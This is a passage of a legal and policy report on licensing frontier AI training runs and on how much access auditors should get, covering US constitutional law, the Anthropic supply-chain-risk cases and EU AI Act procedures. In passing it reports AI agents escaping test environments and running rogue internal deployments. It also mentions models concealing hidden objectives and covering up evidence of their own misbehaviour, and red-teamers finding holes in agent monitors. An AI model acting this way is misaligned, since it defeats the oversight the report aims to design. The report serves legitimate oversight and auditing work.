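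Export controls are a strong legal basis for keeping weights and chips from foreigners, but a weak one for licensing a domestic training run, because a company that trains a model in the United States with American staff exports nothing. However, the rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so officials could disrupt a run by barring a laboratory's foreign engineers from working on it, much as the June letter disrupted Anthropic's service. A judge might see this as an attempt to license training indirectly. Congress has also exempted most export decisions from ordinary judicial review, which would count against the scheme if a court applied *Freedman*.

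LawAI lists the International Emergency Economic Powers Act among the more promising laws, but a 2026 ruling made it less promising. The Act lets the president regulate transactions involving foreign interests after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), six justices held that the power to "regulate" imports did not include tariffs, and three of them relied on the major questions doctrine. It would be harder still to read the Act as authorising a permit system for American companies' training runs.

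The two accounts agree that a full licensing scheme needs new legislation. A sentence in the statute forbidding anyone to start a covered run without a permit would answer the major questions objection. *Loper Bright* requires more careful drafting. If the law counted operations "used in training", for instance, a judge would decide whether that included the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. Congress could avoid the problem by expressly letting the agency define the term within stated limits.

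Speed would still be a problem. Mark and Scher count up to 90 days for the White House to review a proposed rule, 30 to 60 days for public comment and up to 90 more for a second White House review. That could total eight months, not counting the time needed to write the rule. Getting a new application form approved might take even longer, since the steps they list add up to 268 days. The law on official forms applies only to questions put to ten or more people. Fewer than ten laboratories might need permits, but the government's regulations assume that any general rule affects at least ten people.

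One proposal is for Congress to exempt AI approval from both White House review and advance public comment. A complete exemption would go too far, because comments help catch mistakes and courts can strike down a rule that ignores an important problem. Review and comment also delay only general rules, not decisions on individual permits. Congress could write the first thresholds into the law and let the agency change them immediately and take public comment afterwards.

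### What hearing would a developer get?

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking away "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", but the hope of getting a permit does not count as property. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a college declined to renew a teacher's one-year contract and gave no reason. The Supreme Court held that the college owed him no hearing, because his contract gave him no claim to a second year.

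A developer's legal position before it gets a permit therefore depends on the wording of the law. If officials "may" grant a permit when they think it wise, the developer has little claim to one. If they "shall" grant one to any applicant that meets listed requirements, several appeals courts would recognise a protected interest even before approval, though the Supreme Court has never settled the point. The clear standards that help a permit survive a free-speech challenge would also give applicants a stronger claim to a hearing. That would add little extra burden, since a decent permit process would include a hearing anyway.

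Once a developer has a permit, the government normally has to hear the developer's side before revoking it. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia suspended the licences of uninsured drivers after an accident unless they put up money for possible damages, without asking whether they might have been at fault. The Supreme Court required a hearing on that question before suspension. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), judges decide how much procedure is necessary by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, how much an additional safeguard would reduce that risk, and the delay or expense the safeguard would impose on the government.

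Suppose officials want to stop the run in example A because of an alarming test score. If they halted it first and held a hearing within ten days, the idle chips would waste up to about $19 million, at the $1.9 million a day estimated earlier. Holding the hearing first would avoid that waste but leave outsiders exposed to the danger for up to ten days. A court would probably accept an immediate halt if the score suggested that the model could soon escape, because courts have long let officials seize spoiled food before hearing from its owner. It would be less likely to accept one over a late report.

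Mark and Scher suggest that permits should lapse unless developers renew them, so that nobody acquires an indefinite right to train. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies, however, a licence for a continuing activity does not expire while the agency considers a timely request for renewal. A laboratory that applied on time could therefore keep training until the agency decided. If Congress wanted a permit to end at a checkpoint, it would have to exempt training permits from that rule.

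### What the Anthropic rulings add

Two federal courts have ruled on how the government treated Anthropic after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred military contractors from dealing with it. Neither case was about licensing or the June export controls.

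On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had retaliated against the company for criticising them and had given it no notice of their reasons. Anthropic saw those reasons, set out in a four-page memo, only during the lawsuit. In it, officials warned that the company could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic's undisputed evidence was that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, so a hearing could have corrected the error. Lin held that without a real emergency, the government should have disclosed its unclassified evidence and let the company reply before acting.

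The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, in a separate case about a parallel designation under a different law. It held by two votes to one that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under that law or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military needed. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because the law before it depended on what Anthropic did and not on its motives, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions",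 as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

Both disputes concerned the government's choice of suppliers, where it has more freedom than when it regulates what companies do with their own computers. A developer that lost a training permit should therefore get at least as much procedural protection as Lin required. Her ruling would also help a developer that lost its permit for criticising the government, since officials may not punish criticism even if training itself is not speech. The Washington decision is more useful to a regulator, because refusing a permit would also rest on a prediction about a model, and judges may defer to such predictions when national security is involved.

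### What Congress could and could not fix

Congress could remove the biggest present obstacle, the lack of authority, by enacting a permit law that states who decides, which runs need approval and how the agency may update the thresholds. To protect the scheme if a court unexpectedly held that training was speech, the law could provide that *Freedman*'s deadlines and burden of proof would then apply automatically. Congress should keep any rule about a model's answers separate from the security rules, so that a court could strike down one without the other.

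A permit law could reduce disputes over hearings by specifying when a permit begins and ends, what evidence the developer may see and which emergencies justify stopping a run before a hearing. Penalties for training without a permit would be safest from legal challenge if an ordinary federal court imposed them. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people facing fines for securities fraud had a right to a jury, and developers facing large fines might claim the same right.

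The courts would decide whether training is speech, and Congress could not make a broad ban on publishing AI research constitutional by calling the research secret. It also could not let officials use permits to punish critics, or deny a developer a fair hearing when there is no emergency. Even under the best-written law, officials would need evidence for their decisions, and they might well lose if they refused a permit based on a four-page memo that misunderstood how the model worked.

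## What access do auditors need, and when should a judge approve it first?

The Pentagon's four-page memo was wrong about whether Anthropic could switch off a model after delivering it, which an outside examiner could have checked. Checking facts like this requires access to a laboratory's records, staff or models. Deeper access lets an examiner establish more, but it also exposes more secrets to leaks and theft. Whether a judge should approve the access first depends on what the examiner wants to see and whether the examiner is acting for the state.

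### Eight kinds of access

The table lists the main kinds of audit access, roughly from least to most intrusive. Internal activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer.

| Access | What it can establish | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Whether the laboratory has safety rules and a sound argument for them | Trade secrets and security plans |
| Staff interviews | Whether people follow the rules | Confidences, and the careers of staff who speak frankly |
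| Queries to the released model | What an ordinary customer can get it to do | Almost nothing new |
| Queries without safeguards | What it could do for someone who got around the safeguards | Dangerous answers, and outside computers if the test is badly contained |
| Training logs | Which behaviour the training rewarded, and whether the model misbehaved along the way | The training recipe, and user conversations if the developer trained on them |
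| Fine-tuning | Abilities that the model has but does not normally show | A new and possibly more dangerous version of the model |
| Weights and internal activations | How the model reaches an answer, and whether it is the same model that customers use | The model itself |
| Permanent presence | Whether the laboratory is as careful when it is not expecting visitors | Potentially everything above |

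The order is only approximate. Any customer can already query a released model, so letting auditors query it exposes less than an interview does. Querying can also miss rare behaviour. If a model turned destructive in one conversation in 100,000, an auditor who held 30,000 random conversations with it would have about a 26% chance of seeing this at least once (1 − 0.99999^30,000). An auditor with the weights could use them to search for the inputs that trigger the behaviour.

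Weights are also the easiest thing on the list to carry away. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. A thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy them in under five hours.

Attackers also target auditors. In March 2026 they stole a key that METR used to run public models, as METR (2026) disclosed in August. Attackers later probed METR's systems, but METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. It sorts confidential information into six levels and limits who can see it (METR, 2026). An auditor who held several laboratories' weights would attract far more determined thieves.

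### What deeper access finds

Auditors have "black-box" access when they can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that this is too little for a serious audit. Attacks designed using the model's weights find failures that ordinary questioning misses, and fine-tuning can reveal hidden abilities. The paper also argues that auditors should see how the developer built and tested the model.

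The 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, led by Anthropic, supports giving auditors more than query access. Researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only query the model and failed. The experiment covered only one model with one planted fault, and the teams may have differed in skill as well as access. The training data also contained important clues, so the result does not show that auditors always need the weights.

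*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four assurance levels, which rank audits by how much a reader can safely conclude from them.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Access | Can detect | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks, $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions, with safeguards on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that are hard to draw out, and any deliberate concealment |
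| 2 | Months, $1 million or more | Deeper technical access, safety cases, interviews, past incidents | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas nobody sampled, and undeclared runs |
| 3 | Years, several million dollars a year | All models including weights, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and large undeclared runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
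| 4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate, well-funded deception | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. The cost estimates are loose, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since renting the chips in example A for half a day would cost about as much as a basic level 2 audit.

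They also warn against auditing only the product that customers see. A laboratory keeps many versions of a model, and its internal tools may have broader permissions than its public ones. An auditor could truthfully report that the flagship model was well controlled and still give a false impression of the company.

The levels rest on expert judgment, but METR's recent work broadly fits them. Access to documents allowed METR to identify a weak argument. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey it cited was poor evidence about the overall risk. The review did not establish whether the conclusion was false.

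Testers who worked on the companies' own systems found more specific faults. METR's *Updates* reports that one employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI in October, with a colleague from Redwood Research, had the same result. A laboratory's documents can't describe weaknesses the laboratory doesn't know about, so auditors who only read documents could miss them.

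Four companies gave METR non-public information for a wider study in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without permission, but not ones that were hard to shut down. Customers could not have established this by querying a released model.

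Auditors need time and freedom to report their findings, as well as deep technical access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators often get little time and limited information. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received a version without safeguards and could read the model's raw reasoning. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published (METR, 2026).

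### The embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same at his. Three months later, Anthropic has come closer than OpenAI to keeping the promise.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, was awkward because the two companies already ran a joint business group and Anthropic agreed to fund the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such arrangements, arguing that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the laboratory.

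METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced on 15 October, is better. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk team, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)).

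That right to comment is useful because outsiders find redactions hard to judge. In March, METR (2026) checked five redactions in an earlier Anthropic report. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but one of those four contained only commercially sensitive information. METR still agreed that publishing any of the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk.

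Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which government examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the scheme look stronger than it is, because Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

The agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November are narrower. Apollo Research has six people working inside the company for four months. They will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence but may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can prove it independently. It can, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce has six weeks to assess the company's alignment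 tests, and Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

METR's part of the OpenAI work is the most relevant to training permits. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using saved checkpoints, the model's recorded attempts at tasks and the company's monitoring records. An official renewing a permit halfway through such a run would want the same evidence.

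The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but argues that they give evaluators far less access than employees have. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, can speak only to certain people, and are not tasked with checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. That criticism is fair, though the projects may still expand, since OpenAI calls them a first phase.

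Staff may also be less frank in interviews than they seem. In October OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Either way, staff who saw the firings have a reason to say less. A law that gave auditors access to "personnel" would achieve little unless it also protected the people they interview.

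### When does a private auditor act for the state?

The Fourth Amendment restrains the government and those who act for it. METR works at Anthropic under a contract, so it needs no warrant, however much it sees. If it chose to share its findings with the government, officials could probably use them. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a freight company opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents didn't need a warrant to look again at what the employees had already found. The Fourth Amendment would probably apply if officials had asked METR to look on their behalf.

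An audit that a statute compels is harder to treat as private. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required private railways to test crews for drugs after serious accidents and allowed tests in some other cases. The Court applied the Fourth Amendment even to the optional tests, because the government had encouraged them, claimed a right to the results and barred crews from refusing.

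The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would be at least as close to the state as those railways were. The largest developers would have to hire one and could be fined for withholding access. The verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. A court would therefore probably treat the verifier's demands as government demands.

It is less clear that the Act's yearly compliance auditors count as government searchers, since the developer picks them and the government normally gets a redacted report. Listed companies have long had to hire outside accountants, who do not usually count as government searchers. But using a private auditor gives a company little lasting secrecy. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the Court refused to shield an accounting firm's working papers about a client from the tax authorities. Officials might likewise demand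 anything an AI auditor had written down under the lenient *Morton Salt* test.

Even if a verifier counts as the state, some audits may not need a warrant. In *Skinner*, the Court upheld the drug tests without warrants, partly because the rules left the railways little choice about whom to test. But the law that creates the verifier would have to put similar limits on what the verifier may demand.

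### Could laboratories lose the protection of a warrant?

Frontier AI is probably not a closely regulated industry today, so a company that trains language models has a stronger claim than a gun dealer to insist on a warrant before an inspection. The state laws mostly require developers to publish plans and report incidents, and in *Patel* the Supreme Court refused to treat ordinary licensing and sanitary rules as close regulation.

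The FRONTIER Act could change this. Large developers would have to register, meet minimum safety requirements, report incidents and undergo yearly audits, and the largest would have a verifier reporting at least twice a year. With these duties and a legislative finding that a model could kill more than 50 people, AI development would look much more like mining than innkeeping. A developer would reply, as the kennel owners did in *Johnson v. Smith*, that the inspection clause under challenge cannot itself prove that the industry is closely regulated, but the other duties might still be enough to prove it.

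The government would then struggle to satisfy the rest of the *Burger* test. It must show that inspections without a warrant are necessary, but most audits of AI models are planned weeks ahead, and a company cannot hide a model that serves millions of customers in the time a judge takes to read an application. The case for surprise inspections is stronger for logs and undeclared internal models. The statute must also limit the inspectors' discretion, and a power to examine "any area of concern" (part of Brundage and colleagues' level 3) would not do so. A company can agree to such a power by contract, but the same power claimed by the state would resemble the general warrants that the founders banned.

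The exception would also do little to help officials obtain user conversations. It is based on the idea that the owner of a dangerous business should expect inspections, but someone who asks a chatbot about a divorce has not entered a regulated trade. After *Chatrie*, that person may well have Fourth Amendment rights in the company's records.

A government that issued training permits might try to avoid all this by making every applicant consent to inspection. *Biswell* gives some support for this approach, since the gun dealer had accepted inspections along with his licence. Trade secret law gives more support. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker's secret data were property, but that the government could require the company to submit data in return for permission to sell its pesticides, as long as the company knew the terms beforehand. In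 *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to extend this reasoning to farmers who had to give up part of their raisin crop, because selling raisins was not a special privilege and raisins, unlike pesticides, were not dangerous.

Frontier training is closer to pesticides, so Congress could probably make inspection of the run a condition of the permit. That condition should be closely tied to the reason for the permit. Requiring access to the run's logs and containment systems would be defensible. Requiring consent to searches of every office for as long as the company existed would invite the challenge that the court revived in *Johnson v. Smith*. A developer also cannot waive its users' rights by signing a permit application that they never saw.

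### What the audit laws and bills would allow

The U.S. House of Representatives bill gives yearly compliance auditors and licensed verifiers access to all records, staff and systems that are "reasonably necessary" for their work. It does not exclude user conversations, which Anthropic withheld from METR. Their access differs mainly in the restrictions a developer can impose. A developer may require a compliance auditor to work on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and forbid copying. Its security rules for a licensed verifier must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored".

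The bill would also leave sensitive material in more places than necessary. The verifier and the developer must both keep the materials that support each report for at least five years. This helps with later checks of the verifier's work, but it gives a thief two targets. Requiring the verifier to leave the most sensitive items in a sealed archive at the laboratory would still allow those checks. Verifiers would also be immune from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm, which weakens their incentive to be careful.

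Neither access clause requires a judge's approval. A developer that refused a verifier could be fined up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General would have to go to court to collect. That gives the developer some chance to be heard, but the fines would apparently accumulate in the meantime. After 60 days of litigation, a company that honestly believed a demand was excessive could owe $60 million. *Patel* requires that a company have a chance to object before being penalised, and since *Ex parte Young* (1908) the Supreme Court has been hostile to fines so heavy that they deter people from challenging a law in court. Congress could solve the problem by stopping the daily fines while a judge considers a good-faith objection.

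Officials may demand the verifier's unredacted report and its supporting materials. Refusing this demand is not on the list of violations that lead to fines, so the government would have to ask a court for an injunction. The omission may be a drafting error, but it lets the developer have a court review the demand before complying, which the verifier clause does not. However, the verifier must also hand over the same materials on request, and it has less reason to object.

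The Under Secretary for AI Security, a new official in the Commerce Department, could also order an extra assessment at any time to check earlier findings, see whether the developer had fixed problems, or follow up on a significant change in risk. The last purpose is broad. Published triggers, such as an incident report or a new model scoring above a stated test threshold, would make it harder to single out a laboratory that had displeased the president.

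Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq. The Fourth Amendment binds states too, so a developer could raise the *Skinner* argument against an Illinois audit. The FRONTIER Act would replace the Illinois requirement, and Trahan's office names SB 315 among the laws that the bill's override clause targets. Each large developer would still be audited yearly, but Illinois could not require a deeper audit.

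California's AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let the public report their misconduct. The bill covers who may audit rather than what they may see, but a judge would find it easier to trust an auditor with sensitive material if a public body could revoke that auditor's enrolment.

### An incident file

Suppose an agent escapes from a laboratory's test environment and the regulator orders the laboratory to hand over its file on the incident. As Tom's Guide describes it, METR's approach to investigating such incidents requires transcripts of the agent's actions, interviews with staff and details of the training that may have encouraged the behaviour.

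The regulator should not need a judge's approval before demanding the file. Because the demand is limited to the incident, it should easily pass the weak *Morton Salt* test for documents. The order should name the incident, the dates and the kinds of record, and the laboratory should be able to take an objection to a judge before any fine begins. But if the transcripts include customers' conversations, the laboratory should remove those conversations unless the regulator gets a warrant. And if officials are collecting evidence to prosecute an employee, they should expect to need a criminal warrant for a search, as the fire investigators did in *Tyler*.

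On-site review matters less here than for the other requests. It would still make sense for the few pages that explain exactly how the agent got out, because a copy would help the next attacker.

### Queries without safeguards

Next, the regulator wants to question a version of the model without safeguards, to find out how much it could help someone attack a power grid. The main danger is to outsiders, since the questioning reveals no user's secrets and need not expose the weights. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations after break-ins by its models, then resumed them with stronger isolation, live monitoring and stricter requirements for the testers, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*.

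A warrant would do little to reduce that danger, because a judge is no better placed than the regulator to assess whether a test environment is secure. The law should instead set a standard programme of tests for every model above a stated level, with isolation rules that technical experts have reviewed. Routine tests would not need individual approval, much as mine inspectors did not need it when Congress had fixed the frequency and subject of their visits. The laboratory could still object if officials went beyond the programme.

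Officials should need an administrative warrant to test one laboratory outside the programme, or to run the unguarded model on their own computers. The application should name the model version, the abilities to be tested, the number of days and the people with access, and should explain why the standard tests were not enough. No warrant is needed if the laboratory agrees to the tests and hosts them. However, a laboratory that hosts the tests might watch the questions and train its next model to pass. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that hide the examiner's work from the laboratory and the laboratory's secrets from the examiner.

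### Copies of weights, with user logs

The most intrusive request is for a copy of the weights together with six months of user logs, so that officials can see how criminals are misusing the model. A judge should consider access to the weights and access to the logs separately, because a good reason to study the model does not justify reading its users' conversations.

Officials should always need a warrant to take weights away. The application should specify:

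1. the exact version, identified by its hash, a short code computed from the weights that changes if any of them does;
2. the question that officials want to answer, and the tests that would answer it;
3. why queries, fine-tuning or an examination at the laboratory would not be enough;
4. the computers that will hold the copy, who may use them and who has tested their security;
5. when officials will delete the copy, and what they may do with evidence of anything else.

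The third item will decide most applications. Officials can study weights and activations on the laboratory's own machines, and the hash lets them check that the laboratory has given them the model it sells. They would need their own copy only if they distrusted those machines or had classified tests that they could not bring into the laboratory. Even then, a secure enclave (hardware that keeps data hidden from whoever owns the computer) might make a copy unnecessary. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but so far only with small systems that no customer uses.

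If the weights stay in the building, a leak is much less likely, which weakens the main reason for requiring a judge's approval beforehand. But judges have long treated entry to private premises as a serious intrusion in itself, and under *See* and *Barlow's* an inspector whom the company turns away generally needs a warrant. An order requiring the laboratory to provide a room, a terminal and a technician would avoid a forced entry. The laboratory could take its objections to a judge first, and if it refused to comply, officials would have to go to court, as Congress required of mine inspectors. These protections should be enough for an on-site examination.

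On-site review does much less to protect user logs, since reading a conversation invades the user's privacy wherever it happens. Officials who want the records of particular suspects should get a criminal warrant for those accounts. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 already requires one for some stored messages, and if it covers chatbots, an administrative warrant would not be enough.

To estimate how common misuse is, officials need only a random sample of conversations, not six months of logs. The laboratory could draw 3,000 conversations and remove the names. If none contained serious misuse, officials could be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000, by the same arithmetic as for containment trials. Conversations often identify people even without names, so a judge should approve the sampling method once, and an independent auditor rather than an investigator should read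 the sample.

### Would approval slow an inspection or warn the laboratory?

A judge can grant a warrant secretly and within hours, and in a real emergency officials can act without one. Requiring a warrant therefore need not delay an audit or give a dishonest laboratory the chance to destroy evidence, which are the usual objections. An application that explains why officials need a copy of the weights may take days to write, but they should be able to give that explanation before they copy two terabytes of a laboratory's model.

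The objection is stronger against pre-compliance review, which does warn the laboratory. In *Patel* the Court suggested that officers could guard a hotel's register until a judge had ruled, but guarding a server would not stop an employee from wiping it from home. The law could instead require the laboratory to preserve evidence from the moment the demand arrives, with a heavy penalty for deletion. It would be better to have a third party hold a sealed, continuously updated copy of the important logs, so that deleting the originals would not destroy the evidence. This would also help with a newer problem, which METR raised in October, that AI systems may cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour. The copy should not include model weights, because it would be worth stealing.

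Judges could not approve every request in a continuous audit, where an examiner might open hundreds of files a week. *Camara* suggests an alternative. A judge could approve the inspection plan once a year, covering the systems that examiners may monitor and the criteria for looking more closely. Examiners would have to return to the judge only if they wanted to go beyond the plan, by copying weights or reading identifiable conversations.

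## How does European law control access to a company's models?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office and can demand access to a model's weights without asking a judge first. The Commission decides whether the developer has complied and how much to fine it if it hasn't. The developer can go to court only after the Commission has made its demand. European judges have accepted a similar arrangement for searches of business premises, provided that the searches are strictly limited and a court can fully review them afterwards.

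### From notification to recall

The EU AI Act does not require permission to train a model. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The notice can therefore fall due during training.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. It normally starts by asking for information. It can request the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance, according to the official text on its *Article 91* page. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline.

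If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office may evaluate the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it may also evaluate a model without requesting answers first, to investigate "systemic risks", which include help with biological weapons and loss of control over a model. Before evaluating a model, it must consult a board of member state representatives, but it does not need their consent.

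Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A Commission spokesman publicly mentioned recalls in September, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's escaped agents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that officials had not publicly mentioned recalls over specific incidents before.

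Refusing the Commission access to a model is sufficient ground for a fine of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, even if its model turned out to be harmless.

### What an access decision may demand

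The Act mentions only programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, requires a decision requesting access to specify the technical means, tools and components that the European Commission wants, the conditions of access and the time limit. The decision may also set a minimum connection speed, so that a developer cannot frustrate an evaluation by providing a connection that is too slow to use.

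The Commission may demand:

- use of the model through a programming interface, or through the developer's internal systems;
- the source code;
- the model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while using it.

Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* shows that the March draft contained almost the same list, so the public consultation did little to narrow it. Under the final text, access may include everything the developer's employees can see, but "is not limited to" that. This goes further than METR's agreement with Anthropic.

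The main limit is that access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". The general EU principle of proportionality also requires officials to choose the least intrusive method that would work. But the regulation does not require them to explain in their decision why querying the model would be insufficient, where they will keep any weights, or when they will delete them. It also does not specify whether access to weights means taking a copy or examining them on the developer's machines. The Commission is building secure environments where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), so it may well want copies of some. It could settle these points in the conditions of each decision.

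The rule on logging is harder to defend. The Commission may require a developer to switch off any logs that would record what officials do with the model, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. This keeps the developer from learning the test questions, but it also prevents the developer from using those logs to check whether an official copied the weights or looked at something that the decision did not cover. An independent third party could instead keep a sealed log, which a court could open if the developer later complained.

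### Experts, secrets and the right to reply

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It may choose them through an open call, from a standing list, from the scientific panel that advises it on AI, or through ordinary public procurement. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert. Strictly banning experts who have them might exclude much of the field, since METR and Apollo Research have both been working inside the companies the Commission is most likely to evaluate.

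The developer may object to an expert in writing. The Commission may end an appointment on grounds that include an objection that "manifestly and unequivocally" proves the expert does not qualify. This is a high bar, and the Commission decides whether the developer has met it.

Experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before it appoints them. The regulation does not set a specific security standard, such as how strong an attacker an expert's computers should be able to resist. This omission is serious when an expert holds a copy of the model's weights, though it hardly matters when the expert only queries the model.

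A developer has a much stronger right to be heard before a fine than before an access decision. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The draft had allowed 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The developer can also see the documents behind the findings, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the whole unredacted file, except the Commission's internal papers, but may not share those secrets with the developer.

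The regulation has no comparable procedure before an access decision. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first but does not have to. Article 94 of the Act, which applies procedural rights from EU product-safety law, might help a developer somewhat. That law normally gives companies at least ten working days to comment before an official decision, except in urgent cases. Even if Article 94 covers access decisions, the developer's comments would go to the Commission, not to a neutral party.

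The regulation also lets the Commission order a model kept off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the regulation sets no maximum length for such an order.

### Who reviews the decision, and when

The EU's courts can review all Commission decisions under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. A developer would normally sue in the General Court and could then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. *Article 101 Fines for providers of general purpose AI models* gives the courts "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase the amount.

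This review comes late, since a developer has about two months to sue under the EU treaties and the Commission may demand access sooner than that. Suing does not suspend the decision. The developer has to ask the court separately for a suspension and show that it has an arguable case and would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. A leak of model weights would be irreparable, but the developer would also have to persuade the court that a leak was reasonably likely.

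A developer could instead refuse access and defend itself when the Commission proposed a fine. It would get a hearing before paying anything, but the Commission itself would hold that hearing. Only a developer that wins a suspension in time gets anything like the pre-compliance review that *Patel* requires in the United States.

### Searches without a judge's approval

European courts have ruled on inspectors' power to enter company premises for almost four decades, mostly in cartel cases. In January 1987 the chemical company Hoechst turned away European Commission inspectors because they had no search warrant. The Commission imposed a penalty of 1,000 ECU (a forerunner of the euro) a day, and Hoechst owed 55,000 ECU by the time a German court issued a warrant and it let the inspectors in. The Court of Justice upheld the penalty in *Hoechst* (1989). It held that the fundamental right to respect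 for the home did not cover business premises, but that companies were protected against arbitrary or disproportionate intrusion. If a company resisted, inspectors could enter only with the help of national authorities and had to follow national procedures.

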